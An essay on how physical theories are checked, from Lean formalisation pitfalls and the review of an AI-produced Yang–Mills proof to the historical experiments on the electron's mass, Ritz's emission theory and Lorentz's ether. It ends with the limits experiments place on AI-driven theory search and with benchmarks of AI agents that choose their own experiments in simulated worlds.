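In Lean's standard mathematical library, any number divided by zero is zero, and so is the square root of a negative number. These conventions save work and are harmless if one remembers them. But suppose someone enters the formula for the energy of a moving particle, mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), without restricting v to speeds below c. The energy grows without limit as v approaches c, yet Lean would accept a proof that a particle moving at the speed of light, or at twice that speed, has zero energy.

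Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose an AI assumed that light has speed c for every observer and also, in a definition far from the first assumption, that all observers share the same time. Lean would then accept a proof that moving clocks run slow, a proof that they run fast, and a proof that 1 = 2. To rule this out, someone has to show that the assumptions can all hold together. One way is to give formulas that satisfy them, as the transformation with κ = 1/c² does for Einstein's postulates.

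Definitions can also hide most of a claim. In *New Member* (July 2025), Washburn offered the Lean community a 9,250-line proof of the Yang–Mills existence and mass gap problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The proof contained no added axioms and no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. Its main theorem asserted that some object satisfies a condition called "is_pure_su3_ym", so the theorem's value depended on whether that condition described Yang–Mills theory. Washburn had built the proof on his own axiomatic framework. The mass gap problem was still open in November 2026.

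A theorem can also be correct but narrower than its name suggests. *lgt*, a Lean library for physics, contains a complete proof of a mass gap for Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points, but only when the force is strong. The theorem doesn't cover what happens when physicists shrink the grid to recover continuous space, which for the nuclear force requires making the force between neighbouring points weaker and weaker.

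Even large organisations have made mistakes in translating mathematics into formal language. According to Quanta Magazine, a May 2026 paper by Meta claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks but was full of errors. Critics of a quantum mechanics paper whose main idea came from GPT-5 have raised a related objection, that its calculations tested something other than the stated claim.

### A formula checked inside an accepted theory

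Consistency checks work best when nobody is questioning the theory. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes such a case. It concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the *amplitude* for a collision, which physicists use to calculate how likely the collision is.

Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, called negative and positive helicity. A textbook argument implies that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. Four physicists, working with OpenAI, noticed that the argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons.

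A pattern in a few cases can mislead. If every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the lines cut the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but for six points the maximum is 31, not 32. So the gluon formula needed a proof, which another version of GPT-5.2 produced after about 12 hours.

The researchers then confirmed that the formula satisfies the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds the amplitude for n gluons from amplitudes for fewer. This check can establish the formula for every n, since each case follows from the earlier ones. They also checked the limiting case in which one particle's energy shrinks towards zero, where a known theorem restricts how the amplitude can behave. A wrong formula might still pass this second check.

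All of this shows that the formula follows from the accepted theory of gluons, whether or not that theory is exactly right. A collider couldn't test the formula directly, because the special alignment requires momenta with complex values or a spacetime with two time dimensions.

Another example comes from N = 4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theories of real forces. Nobody thinks it describes the world. Anthropic staff asked Claude for a six-particle amplitude in this theory, to a level of precision called nine loops. According to *AI and Chiral Fermions*, the computing cost $1,000 to $2,000, and the physicist Lance Dixon had techniques that let him validate the answer. The answer can be right even though no experiment could test it.

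### Proving that a theory exists

Yang–Mills theory, which Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954, is a type of theory that describes the three fundamental forces other than gravity. According to 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), physicists have long relied on well-tested approximations and simulations of it, but nobody had proved that the exact theory makes sense. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it does.

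"Exists" has a technical meaning here. Physicists often define such a theory on a grid of points in space and time, where every calculation is finite, and then make the grid finer. The theory exists if the results approach a definite limit that meets certain requirements. For example, it must agree with special relativity, have a lowest possible energy, and describe particles that still affect one another.

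A theory can be useful even if it fails a consistency check. In 2021, Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that in φ⁴ theory in four dimensions, one of the simplest quantum field theories, the particles stop affecting one another as the grid used to define it becomes infinitely fine. Yet physicists describe the Higgs particle with a closely related theory whose predictions agree well with experiment. They treat that theory as an approximation that breaks down at extremely short distances.

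A theory can also pass consistency checks and be false. OpenAI's proof was for *pure* Yang–Mills theory, which contains force-carrying particles but no matter. A world that obeyed it exactly would have no electrons or atoms. The prize problem also requires a proof that covers an infinite family of theories, one for each symmetry group of a certain type, and physicists use only a few of them to describe nature. Even if mathematicians proved that every theory in the family is well defined, physicists would still need experiments to find out which ones describe real forces.

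A committee of five physicists, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in an early update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions in Lean matched the standard ones and whether the formal proof matched the written one. In their statement of 25 November, they explained that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

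OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. This took five experts several weeks, even though physicists had studied Yang–Mills theory for 70 years. A completely new theory would have no standard definition to compare the formal one with.

The committee also released OpenAI's other material on the subject that day, marked as unassessed. OpenAI seems to accept that this kind of work remains to be done. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data".

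### How far Einstein got without experiments

If so many theories pass consistency checks, it is surprising that Einstein found the right one twice. The AI theorist and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued in *Einstein's Speed* (2008) that theorists can get much further by thought alone than scientists usually admit. His main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, completed in 1915.

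Einstein had almost no unexplained data on gravity, except that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Yudkowsky argued that Einstein found his theory by studying the other laws of physics and asking what kind of law would resemble them. Einstein wanted a theory in which someone inside a closed room could not tell whether the room was accelerating or the rest of the universe was accelerating the other way. He also wanted to explain why an object's resistance to being pushed is always proportional to its weight. The new theory had to obey special relativity and conserve energy and momentum. He then wrote down the simplest theory that met these requirements, and it gave the right orbit for Mercury.

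Yudkowsky imagined an alternative history in which physicists kept Newton's theory and added an unexplained correction for each new measurement, such as clocks running faster at high altitude. After decades, someone would combine the corrections into Einstein's equations, and everyone would insist that nobody could have found them from Mercury's orbit alone. Yudkowsky thinks most of Einstein's evidence was about what physical laws are like in general, since each known law made some kinds of new law more likely and others less likely.

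A theorem David Lovelock proved in 1971 partly supports him. It shows that if gravity is the curvature of four-dimensional spacetime, and its equations conserve energy and contain no derivatives beyond the second, they must be Einstein's equations with two free constants. One constant sets the strength of gravity, and the other, the cosmological constant, describes a repulsion or attraction built into empty space. As with κ, reasoning alone determines the equations except for two numbers that must be measured, provided the assumptions are right.

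But Yudkowsky had also written that Einstein made no mistake along the way that required experimental evidence to correct. Scott Aaronson replied in the comments that this didn't match the accounts he had read. From 1913 to 1915 Einstein worked on the wrong equations, because a faulty argument had convinced him to drop his requirement that they keep the same form in all coordinates. He thought equations that met it couldn't work. Aaronson wrote that one of the main reasons Einstein returned to the requirement was that the wrong equations gave an effect for Mercury that was too small by a factor of 2. (The unexplained part of Mercury's motion is 43 arcseconds a century, and the wrong equations gave 18.) Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

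Much of Yudkowsky's case still holds after the exchange, since reducing countless possible theories to a few is a great achievement. But Einstein had used much the same principles to reach the wrong equations, and he believed in them for about two years. Mercury's orbit was an unusually convenient check because astronomers had already measured it.

Einstein's reasoning also misled him in 1911, when he predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by about half the amount that his finished theory gives. A successful measurement would have contradicted him. Another commenter on *Einstein’s Speed* pointed out that several expeditions tried to measure the bending before he corrected the figure, but none of them got results.

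People also remember mainly the theorists whose guesses turned out to be right. Yudkowsky acknowledged this bias, and a commenter asked what share of the people who reasoned as Einstein did had succeeded. Nobody knows, but the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström was one who failed after coming very close. In 1913 he completed a theory of gravity that obeyed special relativity, conserved energy and explained why an object's weight is proportional to its resistance to acceleration. Einstein took it seriously as a rival to his own. The theory contained no contradiction, but it predicted that the Sun would not bend starlight and that Mercury's orbit would turn slightly in the wrong direction.

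## How experiments tested special relativity

When several theories pass consistency checks, physicists look for a *discriminating experiment*, one for which the theories predict measurably different results. Special relativity had four serious rivals in its early years, and experiments eventually ruled out three of them. The first experiment to compare some of these theories contradicted Einstein's and the next supported it, though historians now think that neither was accurate enough to decide. The remaining rival, Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, makes the same predictions as Einstein's, so no experiment can distinguish between them.

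### Three predictions for a fast electron

A moving electric charge carries electric and magnetic fields with it. Speeding the charge up or turning it also changes those fields, which takes extra force, so the charge behaves as if it had extra mass, which grows with speed. Around 1900 several physicists suspected that this extra mass accounted for all of the electron's mass. If so, measuring how the mass grows with speed would reveal how the electron's shape changes as it moves.

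Janssen and Mecklenburg (2004), in *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron*, describe three models from the time, all of them spheres when at rest:

- Max Abraham's electron stays a rigid sphere at every speed. Abraham hoped to derive all of physics from electromagnetism.
- Lorentz's electron shrinks along its direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). Lorentz wanted to explain why no experiment had detected the Earth's motion through the light medium, or ether.
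- The electron that Alfred Bucherer and Paul Langevin proposed independently also shrinks along its motion, but it swells sideways and so keeps the same volume.

Einstein derived his prediction from his two postulates, without a model of the electron. It matches Lorentz's prediction but applies to every kind of matter.

The experiments pushed electrons sideways, so they tested the *transverse mass*, the sideways force divided by the sideways acceleration. The table gives it as a multiple of the rest mass, with β = v/c.

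| Theory | Formula | 0.3c | 0.5c | 0.8c | 0.9c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham | (3/4β²) × [((1 + β²)/2β) × ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − 1] | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 1.82 |
| Bucherer–Langevin | (1 − β²)^(−1/3) | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.74 |
| Lorentz–Einstein | (1 − β²)^(−1/2) | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.67 | 2.29 |

(Einstein's 1905 paper actually gives 1/(1 − β²), or 2.78 at 0.8c, because he defined force in an unusual way. He warned that another definition would give other numbers. The electron's predicted path is the same either way.)

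The electron beams of the time could reach at most about 30% of the speed of light, where the three formulas differ by less than 2%. Radium emits electrons at up to about 90% of the speed of light, where the Lorentz–Einstein value is 26% higher than Abraham's.

Before anyone had made a precise enough measurement, a consistency check favoured the wrong models. One can calculate an electron's resistance to being sped up along its path from either the energy or the momentum of its fields. The two calculations agree for the other two models but, as Abraham pointed out, disagree for Lorentz's. In 1905 the mathematician Henri Poincaré repaired Lorentz's model by adding a pressure that holds the electron together, but then electromagnetism alone could not explain the electron.

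### Kaufmann's result

Walter Kaufmann, a German experimenter, put a speck of radium bromide in an evacuated flask and let its electrons pass through a small hole onto a photographic plate. On the way they crossed an electric field and a magnetic field that pointed in the same direction. The two fields push a moving electron in directions at right angles to each other, so each electron's mark recorded two separate deflections. For small deflections,

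electric deflection ∝ eE/(mv²)

magnetic deflection ∝ eB/(mv)

where e is the electron's charge, m its transverse mass, and E and B the strengths of the fields. Dividing the second by the first leaves vB/E, which gives the speed. Either deflection then gives e/m, and since physicists took the charge to be constant, a fall in e/m meant a rise in mass. The electrons left the radium at many different speeds, so a single exposure drew a whole curve on the plate, with a different speed at each point.

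Kaufmann's measurements of 1901 to 1903 fitted Abraham's formula after some corrections, and he concluded that the electron's mass was purely electromagnetic. Lorentz then showed that his own formula fitted those measurements too. Kaufmann therefore repeated the experiment more precisely and published the results in 1905 and 1906. According to Potters (2019), in *Heuristics versus Norms*, Kaufmann analysed the data in three ways, and the Lorentz–Einstein prediction did worst in all three. He could not decide between Abraham's formula and Bucherer's, but declared that the attempt to base physics on the relativity principle had failed.

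Lorentz wrote to Poincaré in March 1906 that he would have to abandon his hypothesis, describing himself as "at the end of my rope". He may have been less convinced than he sounded. In lectures in New York that spring, he said the hypothesis would very likely have to be abandoned but, as Janssen and Mecklenburg note, still discussed it at length.

### Why Planck and Einstein did not give way

The physicist Max Planck, an early supporter of relativity, reanalysed nine of Kaufmann's data points. Kaufmann had simplified his calculations by converting the measured deflections into infinitely small ones. Planck calculated the electrons' full paths instead, but this made no significant difference, and Abraham's theory was still closer to the data.

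But Planck thought the results would count as evidence for Abraham's theory only if they were much closer to it than to relativity, and they weren't. Kaufmann's figures also implied that some of the electrons had moved faster than light, which both theories ruled out. Planck suspected that something was wrong with the measurement, but he couldn't find out what. The rays might have disturbed the electric field by ionising leftover gas between the plates, but Kaufmann calculated the size of this effect and found that the field was very nearly uniform.

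Physicists argued about this at a meeting in Stuttgart in September 1906. *Variation of Mass with Velocity* (Weinstein, 2012) quotes Kaufmann's reply to Planck that neither Abraham's theory nor Lorentz's agreed with the data, but that Lorentz's deviations were too large to explain away. Abraham got a laugh by saying that since Lorentz's deviations were at least twice as big as his own, his own theory must be twice as good.

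Einstein responded in a review article in 1907. He accepted that the deviations were systematic and that the rival theories fitted the data significantly better. He wrote that only more varied observations could settle whether the deviations came from an unnoticed source of error or relativity was wrong. He still considered the rival theories improbable, because their assumptions about the electron did not follow from any theory that covered a wider range of phenomena.

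This is a reasonable way to treat a verifier that makes mistakes, because its result has to be weighed against how likely each candidate was beforehand, as in the precision formula. Suppose someone initially thought Einstein's theory was 20 times as likely as Abraham's, and that Kaufmann's result was ten times as likely under Abraham's theory as under Einstein's. They should still consider Einstein's theory twice as likely as Abraham's. But the figure of 20 is a judgement, and a stubborn defender of a false theory could choose one just as high.

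Janssen and Mecklenburg think that everyone involved, including Einstein, took these experiments too seriously, especially when the data favoured their own side. In 1918 Einstein told Friedrich Adler, a physicist in prison for assassinating the Austrian prime minister, that experiments had by then confirmed the relativistic law with great precision. Adler replied by quoting three experts who, between 1910 and 1915, had called the question open. Einstein cited three newer papers and said they had "so to speak conclusively shown" that the law was correct.

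### Bucherer changes sides

Bucherer published a new measurement in 1908. He put a radium source between two silvered glass plates a quarter of a millimetre apart, with about 500 volts across them, in a magnetic field of 140 gauss. The electric and magnetic forces on the electrons pointed in opposite directions, and an electron could escape from the narrow gap only if the two forces cancelled. For an electron moving at right angles to the magnetic field, this happens at v = E/B, or about 48% of the speed of light. The magnetic force is weaker on an electron moving at the same speed at a slant to the field, so electrons had to be faster to escape in those directions. Bucherer therefore knew the speed of the electrons leaving in each direction. Beyond the plates, the magnetic field alone bent their paths towards a photographic film.

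He then used each theory's formula to calculate e/m for an electron at rest. The right formula should give the same answer at every speed. Lorentz's nearly did, while the values from Abraham's formula drifted steadily.

Bucherer had wanted a different outcome. He had already given up his constant-volume electron, but in 1907 he proposed another alternative to Einstein's theory, which he later described as only a rule for calculation. It changed the force on an electron moving at a slant to a magnetic field. Weinstein quotes his September 1908 letter to Einstein, in which Bucherer announced that he had proved the relativity principle "beyond any doubt" and disproved his own alternative.

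Adolf Bestelmeyer, who had made similar measurements, disputed Bucherer's result. He argued that electrons might have reached the film even when the forces on them did not quite cancel, and that a single experiment could not establish a law of nature. Bucherer's student Kurt Wolz confirmed the result in 1909, but he used an improved version of the same apparatus, and Bestelmeyer objected that it had the same faults. Günther Neumann dealt with some of these criticisms in 1914, and his results agreed with Lorentz and Einstein for electrons moving at 40% to 70% of the speed of light. After another favourable result from Geneva in 1915, Lorentz wrote that the only objection to the relativity principle had in all probability gone.

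In 1938 the physicists C. T. Zahn and A. H. Spees re-examined the early experiments and concluded that these had shown only that mass increases a great deal with speed, and had not been accurate enough to choose between the formulas. An experiment in 1940, with much better control of the electrons' speeds, matched the Lorentz–Einstein formula to within 1%. By then physicists had better evidence from the fine splitting of lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, which had already favoured relativity over Abraham's theory in 1917.

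An experiment seemed to rule out the right formula in 1906, and another seemed to confirm it in 1908, though the evidence was weaker than it looked. A software developer who suspects a faulty test can run a different one within minutes, but physicists took 35 years to get a deflection measurement that was clearly good enough to test the formula.

Historians disagree about how much the measurements mattered. Michel Janssen suspects that physicists accepted the Lorentz–Einstein formula mainly for theoretical reasons. Potters argues that experiments also played an important part, and that Einstein and Planck both treated the relativity principle as open to experimental test.

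Physicists also learned much less about the electron from the confirmed formula than they had hoped. In 1911 Max Laue showed that any self-contained system gains mass in the same way if it obeys relativity, whatever its shape and whatever holds it together. Janssen and Mecklenburg point out that an electron shaped like a doughnut or a banana would fit the formula just as well as Lorentz's sphere. Lorentz had thought the formula supported his model, but he later said it supported only the relativity principle and left physicists free to imagine any electron they liked.

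### Ritz's theory and the double stars

The electron experiments had little bearing on Ritz's theory, which tried to keep a shared time by changing Maxwell's equations. In his theory, light leaves its source at speed c relative to the source, as a bullet leaves a gun. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 had found that light takes equally long to travel out and back in every direction. Ritz's theory easily accounts for this, because the lamp and mirrors were moving together.

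In 1913 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter tested Ritz's idea on double stars, pairs of stars that circle each other. Suppose one of the stars moves at a speed v of 100 kilometres a second and is 100 light-years away. According to Ritz, its light travels at c + v when the star is approaching the Earth and at c − v when it is receding, where c is the speed of light from a star at rest. Over a distance D the difference in travel time is about 2Dv/c², or 24 days here. If the star completes an orbit every ten days, it goes from receding to approaching in five. The light from the approaching part would set out five days later and arrive 19 days earlier. Astronomers would see the star in several parts of its orbit at once, but real double stars appear to follow ordinary orbits. De Sitter concluded that a star passes on less than 0.2% of its speed to its light.

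Physicists took decades to appreciate a gap in this argument. Space contains thin gas, and light passing through it makes the gas's electrons vibrate and emit new light, which gradually replaces the original beam. In Ritz's theory, the new light would travel at c relative to the gas. In the 1960s, the physicist J. G. Fox pointed out that the speed of starlight could therefore stop depending on the star's motion long before the light reached the Earth, in which case double stars would look normal even if Ritz was right.

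Later tests provided stronger evidence. In 1964 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, timed gamma rays from particles moving at more than 99.9% of the speed of light, c. The rays travelled at c, whereas Ritz's theory predicted nearly 2c. In 1977 Kenneth Brecher repeated de Sitter's argument with X-rays from double stars, because gas affects X-rays far less than visible light. He found that the X-rays gained less than about two billionths of their source's speed. De Sitter's conclusion was right, but his evidence had been much weaker than he and his readers thought.

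### Two theories with the same predictions

Lorentz's theory is harder to dismiss because, in its final form, it uses the same equations as Einstein's. But Lorentz believed that only the frame of reference at rest in the ether gives the true time. *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) describes how he distinguished true time from "local time", a quantity he used in his calculations for moving systems. In 1900, Poincaré gave local time a physical meaning as the time shown by moving clocks that have been synchronized by exchanging light signals.

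An example shows why nobody can detect the ether if Lorentz is right. Suppose a train moves through the ether at 60% of the speed of light. The passengers have a rod that they measure as one light-second long, which is the distance light travels in a second. They send a flash of light along the rod to a mirror at its front end and time the flash's return.

1. Motion through the ether has really shortened the rod to 0.8 light-seconds.
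2. The flash gains on the front of the rod at only 0.4c, so the outward trip takes 2 seconds of true time. On the way back, the flash and the rear of the rod approach each other at 1.6c, so the return takes half a second.
3. The round trip takes 2.5 seconds of true time, but motion through the ether also slows the passengers' clock to 0.8 of its normal rate. The clock therefore shows 2 seconds.

The passengers conclude that light covered two light-seconds in two seconds, so its speed is c. To time the outward trip alone, they would need another clock at the front of the train. If they set it by light signals, assuming that light travels equally fast both ways, it will be 0.6 seconds behind the rear clock, and the outward trip will appear to take exactly one second. Carrying a clock slowly from the rear to the front gives the same setting.

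Einstein would describe the same measurement by saying that light really does travel at c relative to the train. His theory and Lorentz's predict the same reading on every instrument. Lorentz's predictions would also stay the same if the train were at rest in the ether and the ground were moving. His theory therefore has a version for every possible velocity of the ether, and all of them predict the same results.

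Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity are an extreme case of *underdetermination*, where the available evidence fits more than one theory. New measurements eventually ruled out Abraham's theory of the electron and Ritz's theory of light, but they can't rule out Lorentz's theory, because it makes the same predictions as special relativity. A search program that ranked theories by their predictions alone would rank the two equally.

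For years many physicists did not distinguish Lorentz's theory from Einstein's, and spoke of the "Lorentz–Einstein theory". Weinstein notes that Kaufmann, who thought he had refuted both, gave the first clear account of the difference. Physicists later came to prefer Einstein's version for several reasons. The ether frame made no difference to any result. Lorentz also had to assume that every force in nature, including the unknown ones that hold matter together, changes with motion in just the way that hides the ether. In Einstein's theory this is a single requirement on all physical laws, which physicists could use as a guide to new ones. Einstein's theory also led to general relativity.

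These are good reasons for choosing a theory to work with, but they are not measurements. Abraham had made a similar objection, admitting that Lorentz's mass formula was simpler than his own but saying that simplicity counted for nothing until research confirmed the formula. Lorentz himself believed in the ether until he died in 1928. Philosophers still argue about a related question, why moving rods shrink. According to Potters, Harvey Brown defends the view that forces inside the rods cause the shrinking, while Janssen defends the view that the structure of space and time does. Neither doubts Einstein's equations.

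### Three experiments that fix the transformation

In 1949 the American physicist H. P. Robertson asked how much of special relativity one could get from experiments instead of postulates. The derivation that leaves only κ undetermined assumes that no observer is special. Robertson dropped that assumption. He supposed only that there is at least one frame in which light travels at c in every direction, and considered a laboratory moving through it at speed v. In simplified form, his analysis has three unknown numbers, each of which may depend on v:

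- a is the rate of the laboratory's clocks.
- b is the factor by which motion changes lengths along the direction of travel.
- d is the factor by which it changes lengths across that direction.

Write s for √(1 − v²/c²). Light going out and back along an arm of length L, as measured in the laboratory, takes the following times by the laboratory's clock:

arm along the motion: 2abL/(cs²)

arm across the motion: 2adL/(cs)

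Each of three experiments supplies one equation.

| Experiment | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson–Morley, 1887 | The round-trip time is the same in both directions | b = ds |
| Kennedy–Thorndike, 1932 | The round-trip time does not change with the laboratory's speed | ad = s |
| Ives–Stilwell, 1938 | Moving clocks run slow by the factor s | a = s |

Together they give a = s, b = s and d = 1, which are Einstein's values. If distant clocks are set by light signals, the whole transformation follows.

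Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms, each about 11 metres long, and brought them back together to form a pattern of light and dark bands. If the Earth moved through an ether and lengths did not change, turning the instrument by 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern by about 0.4 of the distance between bands. They found a shift of less than a twentieth of that. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike used arms of unequal length and watched for shifts over months, as the Earth's rotation and its path round the Sun changed the laboratory's velocity.

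Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell measured the light from hydrogen atoms moving at about half a percent of the speed of light. Light that the atoms emit forwards has a shorter wavelength than light from atoms at rest, and light that they emit backwards has a longer one. The average of the two would equal the wavelength from atoms at rest unless moving atoms run slow, which would make it longer by about one part in 80,000 at this speed. Ives and Stilwell found the longer average. This was the first direct measurement of time dilation, 33 years after Einstein predicted it. Ives did not accept Einstein's theory, however, and took the result as evidence for Lorentz's ether theory, which it fits equally well.

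Robertson's method also covers only theories that fit his starting assumptions. Ritz's theory does not fit them, because it makes the speed of light depend on the source, so ruling it out takes separate evidence such as the CERN measurement. Within those assumptions, the three tests have become much stricter. In 2015 physicists from Berlin and Perth reported that, in a year of comparing two rotating sapphire oscillators, they found that the speed of light differed between directions by no more than about two parts in 10¹⁸. That limit is roughly a hundred million times stricter than Michelson and Morley's. Modern versions of the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment usually take v to be the Earth's speed relative to the radiation left over from the Big Bang, about 370 kilometres a second. One from 2010 found that any departure from Einstein's prediction is less than about a ten-millionth of v²/c².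 For time dilation, a team in Darmstadt used lithium ions moving at 34% of the speed of light, and in 2014 reported agreement with Einstein's formula to within a few parts in a billion.

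## How experiments limit the speed of AI theory search

An experiment usually takes much longer than a computer check, but a single result can rule out many theories at once. When Ives and Stilwell found that moving atoms run slow, they ruled out every theory in which moving clocks keep normal time, including theories that nobody had written down. So if an AI proposed a million theories, a computer could compare all their predictions with one published measurement.

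### Twenty tests for a million theories

Suppose K candidates all make different predictions, and each experiment has two possible outcomes and never errs. A series of n experiments can turn out in at most 2ⁿ ways. Two candidates that predict the same series of outcomes can't be told apart, so there must be at least as many possible series as candidates:

2ⁿ ≥ K, or n ≥ log₂ K

If each experiment has two possible outcomes, nineteen experiments can turn out in 524,288 ways and twenty in 1,048,576, so distinguishing among a million candidate theories takes at least 20 experiments. A billion candidates take at least 30. Proposing a thousand times as many theories therefore adds only ten experiments to the minimum.

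To reach the minimum, each experiment must split the remaining candidates in half. For example, the consistency checks left a million possible values of κ, the number that separates Einstein's transformation from Newton's. Physicists could put these values in order and measure whether a moving clock runs slower than the middle value predicts. Either result would rule out half of them. An instrument with finer readings could rule out more with each measurement, and one with a thousand distinguishable readings could in principle find the right value in two measurements.

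Other experiments are much less efficient. If each one can only confirm or reject a single candidate theory, finding the right one among a million may take 999,999 experiments. If 99% of the candidates predict the same outcome, an experiment provides on average only 8% as much information as one that splits them evenly. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes how a robotic laboratory can choose informative experiments. Its software keeps a probability for each hypothesis, updates the probabilities after every result, and uses them to pick the next experiment.

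No number of experiments can separate candidates that make the same predictions, such as Lorentz's ether theory and special relativity.

Noise also raises the number of experiments. If each one gives the wrong answer with probability e, independently of the others, it supplies only a fraction of the information that a perfect one would:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

At an error rate of 10% the fraction is 0.53, so narrowing a million candidates to one takes about 38 experiments. At 40% it takes nearly 700. Repeating an experiment doesn't help if the same fault affects every run, as a flaw in Kaufmann's apparatus would have done.

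The calculation also assumes that the right theory is among the million. If it isn't, the experiments will either rule out every candidate or leave a wrong one that happens to fit the results. The experiment that would best split the candidates may also need a machine that nobody has built.

### When theorising takes no time

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. Applied to science, let e now be the share of a research cycle that goes into building and running experiments, and let theorising become s times faster. Then

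overall speed-up = 1 / (e + (1 − e)/s)

Suppose a cycle of theory and experiment lasts ten years, with five spent on each. If an AI made the theorising ten times faster, the cycle would take five and a half years. Even instant theorising could not shorten it below five. If the experiment took nine of the ten years, instant theorising would save only one.

AI can already write up research quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) describes one system that generated complete papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

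Amdahl's law assumes a fixed number of cycles, but better theorising could reduce that number. An AI might design experiments that divide the candidate theories more evenly. It might also find a test in existing data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit, so that there is no wait for a new experiment.

Without such data, the wait can be long. Einstein predicted gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime, in 1916. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders, but other groups built similar detectors and found nothing. The first real detection came on 14 September 2015, 99 years after the prediction, at the two LIGO observatories in the United States. Each observatory compares the lengths of two four-kilometre arms with laser light, and the wave changed those lengths by much less than the width of a proton. Lasers did not exist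 until 1960, and an earlier version of LIGO had run for years without detecting anything.

Physicists took 48 years to find the Higgs boson. Peter Higgs and other theorists published the idea behind it in 1964, but the theory did not predict the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search one range of masses after another. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. Its predecessor closed in 2000 after excluding the lighter part of the range, and the new collider first circulated beams in 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault stopped it for more than a year. On 4 July 2012 two separate teams, using different detectors, announced that they had found the same new particle.

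In both cases, a machine that produced the theory in a second would have barely shortened the wait. Better engineering might have shortened it more, but much of the delay came before anyone had started building a suitable detector.

### AI agents that choose their own experiments

If experiments are scarce, an AI that chooses them well is more valuable than one that only proposes theories. Researchers have begun to measure this skill in simulated worlds.

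In May 2026, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues) introduced 22 such worlds, each with its own law of motion. In one, the force between particles weakens unusually fast with distance. In another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. An AI agent is told only that the laws may differ from ours. In each round, it places test particles, sets their starting speeds and chooses when to measure them, and a simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts how particles move.

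To pass, the agent must satisfy two tests. The program's error on new, noise-free paths has to be below 10% of the natural spread in those paths. The explanation has to score at least 0.9 out of 1 from an AI judge that compares it with a description written by the researchers. These are the results for four of the 11 models:

| Model | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts | Average explanation score | Prediction error |
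|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.4% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 36.4% | 0.59 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 9.1% | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 9.1% | 0.28 | 2.8 |

The five-attempt column reports a form of coverage. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions but passed fewer worlds than Opus 4.7. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

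Two runs of Opus 4.7 in a world where the force periodically reverses direction show how much the choice of experiment matters. In one run, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, so it measured them over much longer times, worked out that the force depends on time, and submitted the right law after four rounds. In the other, it guessed an ordinary force that weakens with distance, then measured over shorter and shorter times, too short for the reversal to show. It confidently submitted the wrong law after five rounds, with 11 still available.

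The researchers also ran tests in which a computer placed the particles at random, to find out whether the agents' choices of experiment helped in general. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better with experiments they had chosen themselves, while the open-source models did about equally well either way.

An AI's predictions about a simulated world can be checked automatically because the world's designers wrote its laws. A computer can compare the predictions with the true paths almost at once, and an experiment just requires another run of the simulator. Nobody has such a program for the real universe. Even in a simulated world, the automatic check covers only the predictions. In a world where the force falls off more slowly than in ordinary gravity, Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law. Its program easily met the standard for accuracy on the new paths, but its explanation scored only 0.5.

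The models in that study are no longer the best, and agents can also improve with practice. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026), a language model turned the records of earlier experiments into short notes on what worked and what went wrong. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 5's explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the world with the reversing force, and from 0.58 to 0.92 in another. But the notes came from earlier runs on the same kind of world, so they may have contained part of the answer.

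The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, built its own test. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a system called Albert, in which copies of a language model do different jobs. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, a Director picks one to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. The last three repeat these steps until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours pass. A Chronicler condenses the records when they grow too long.

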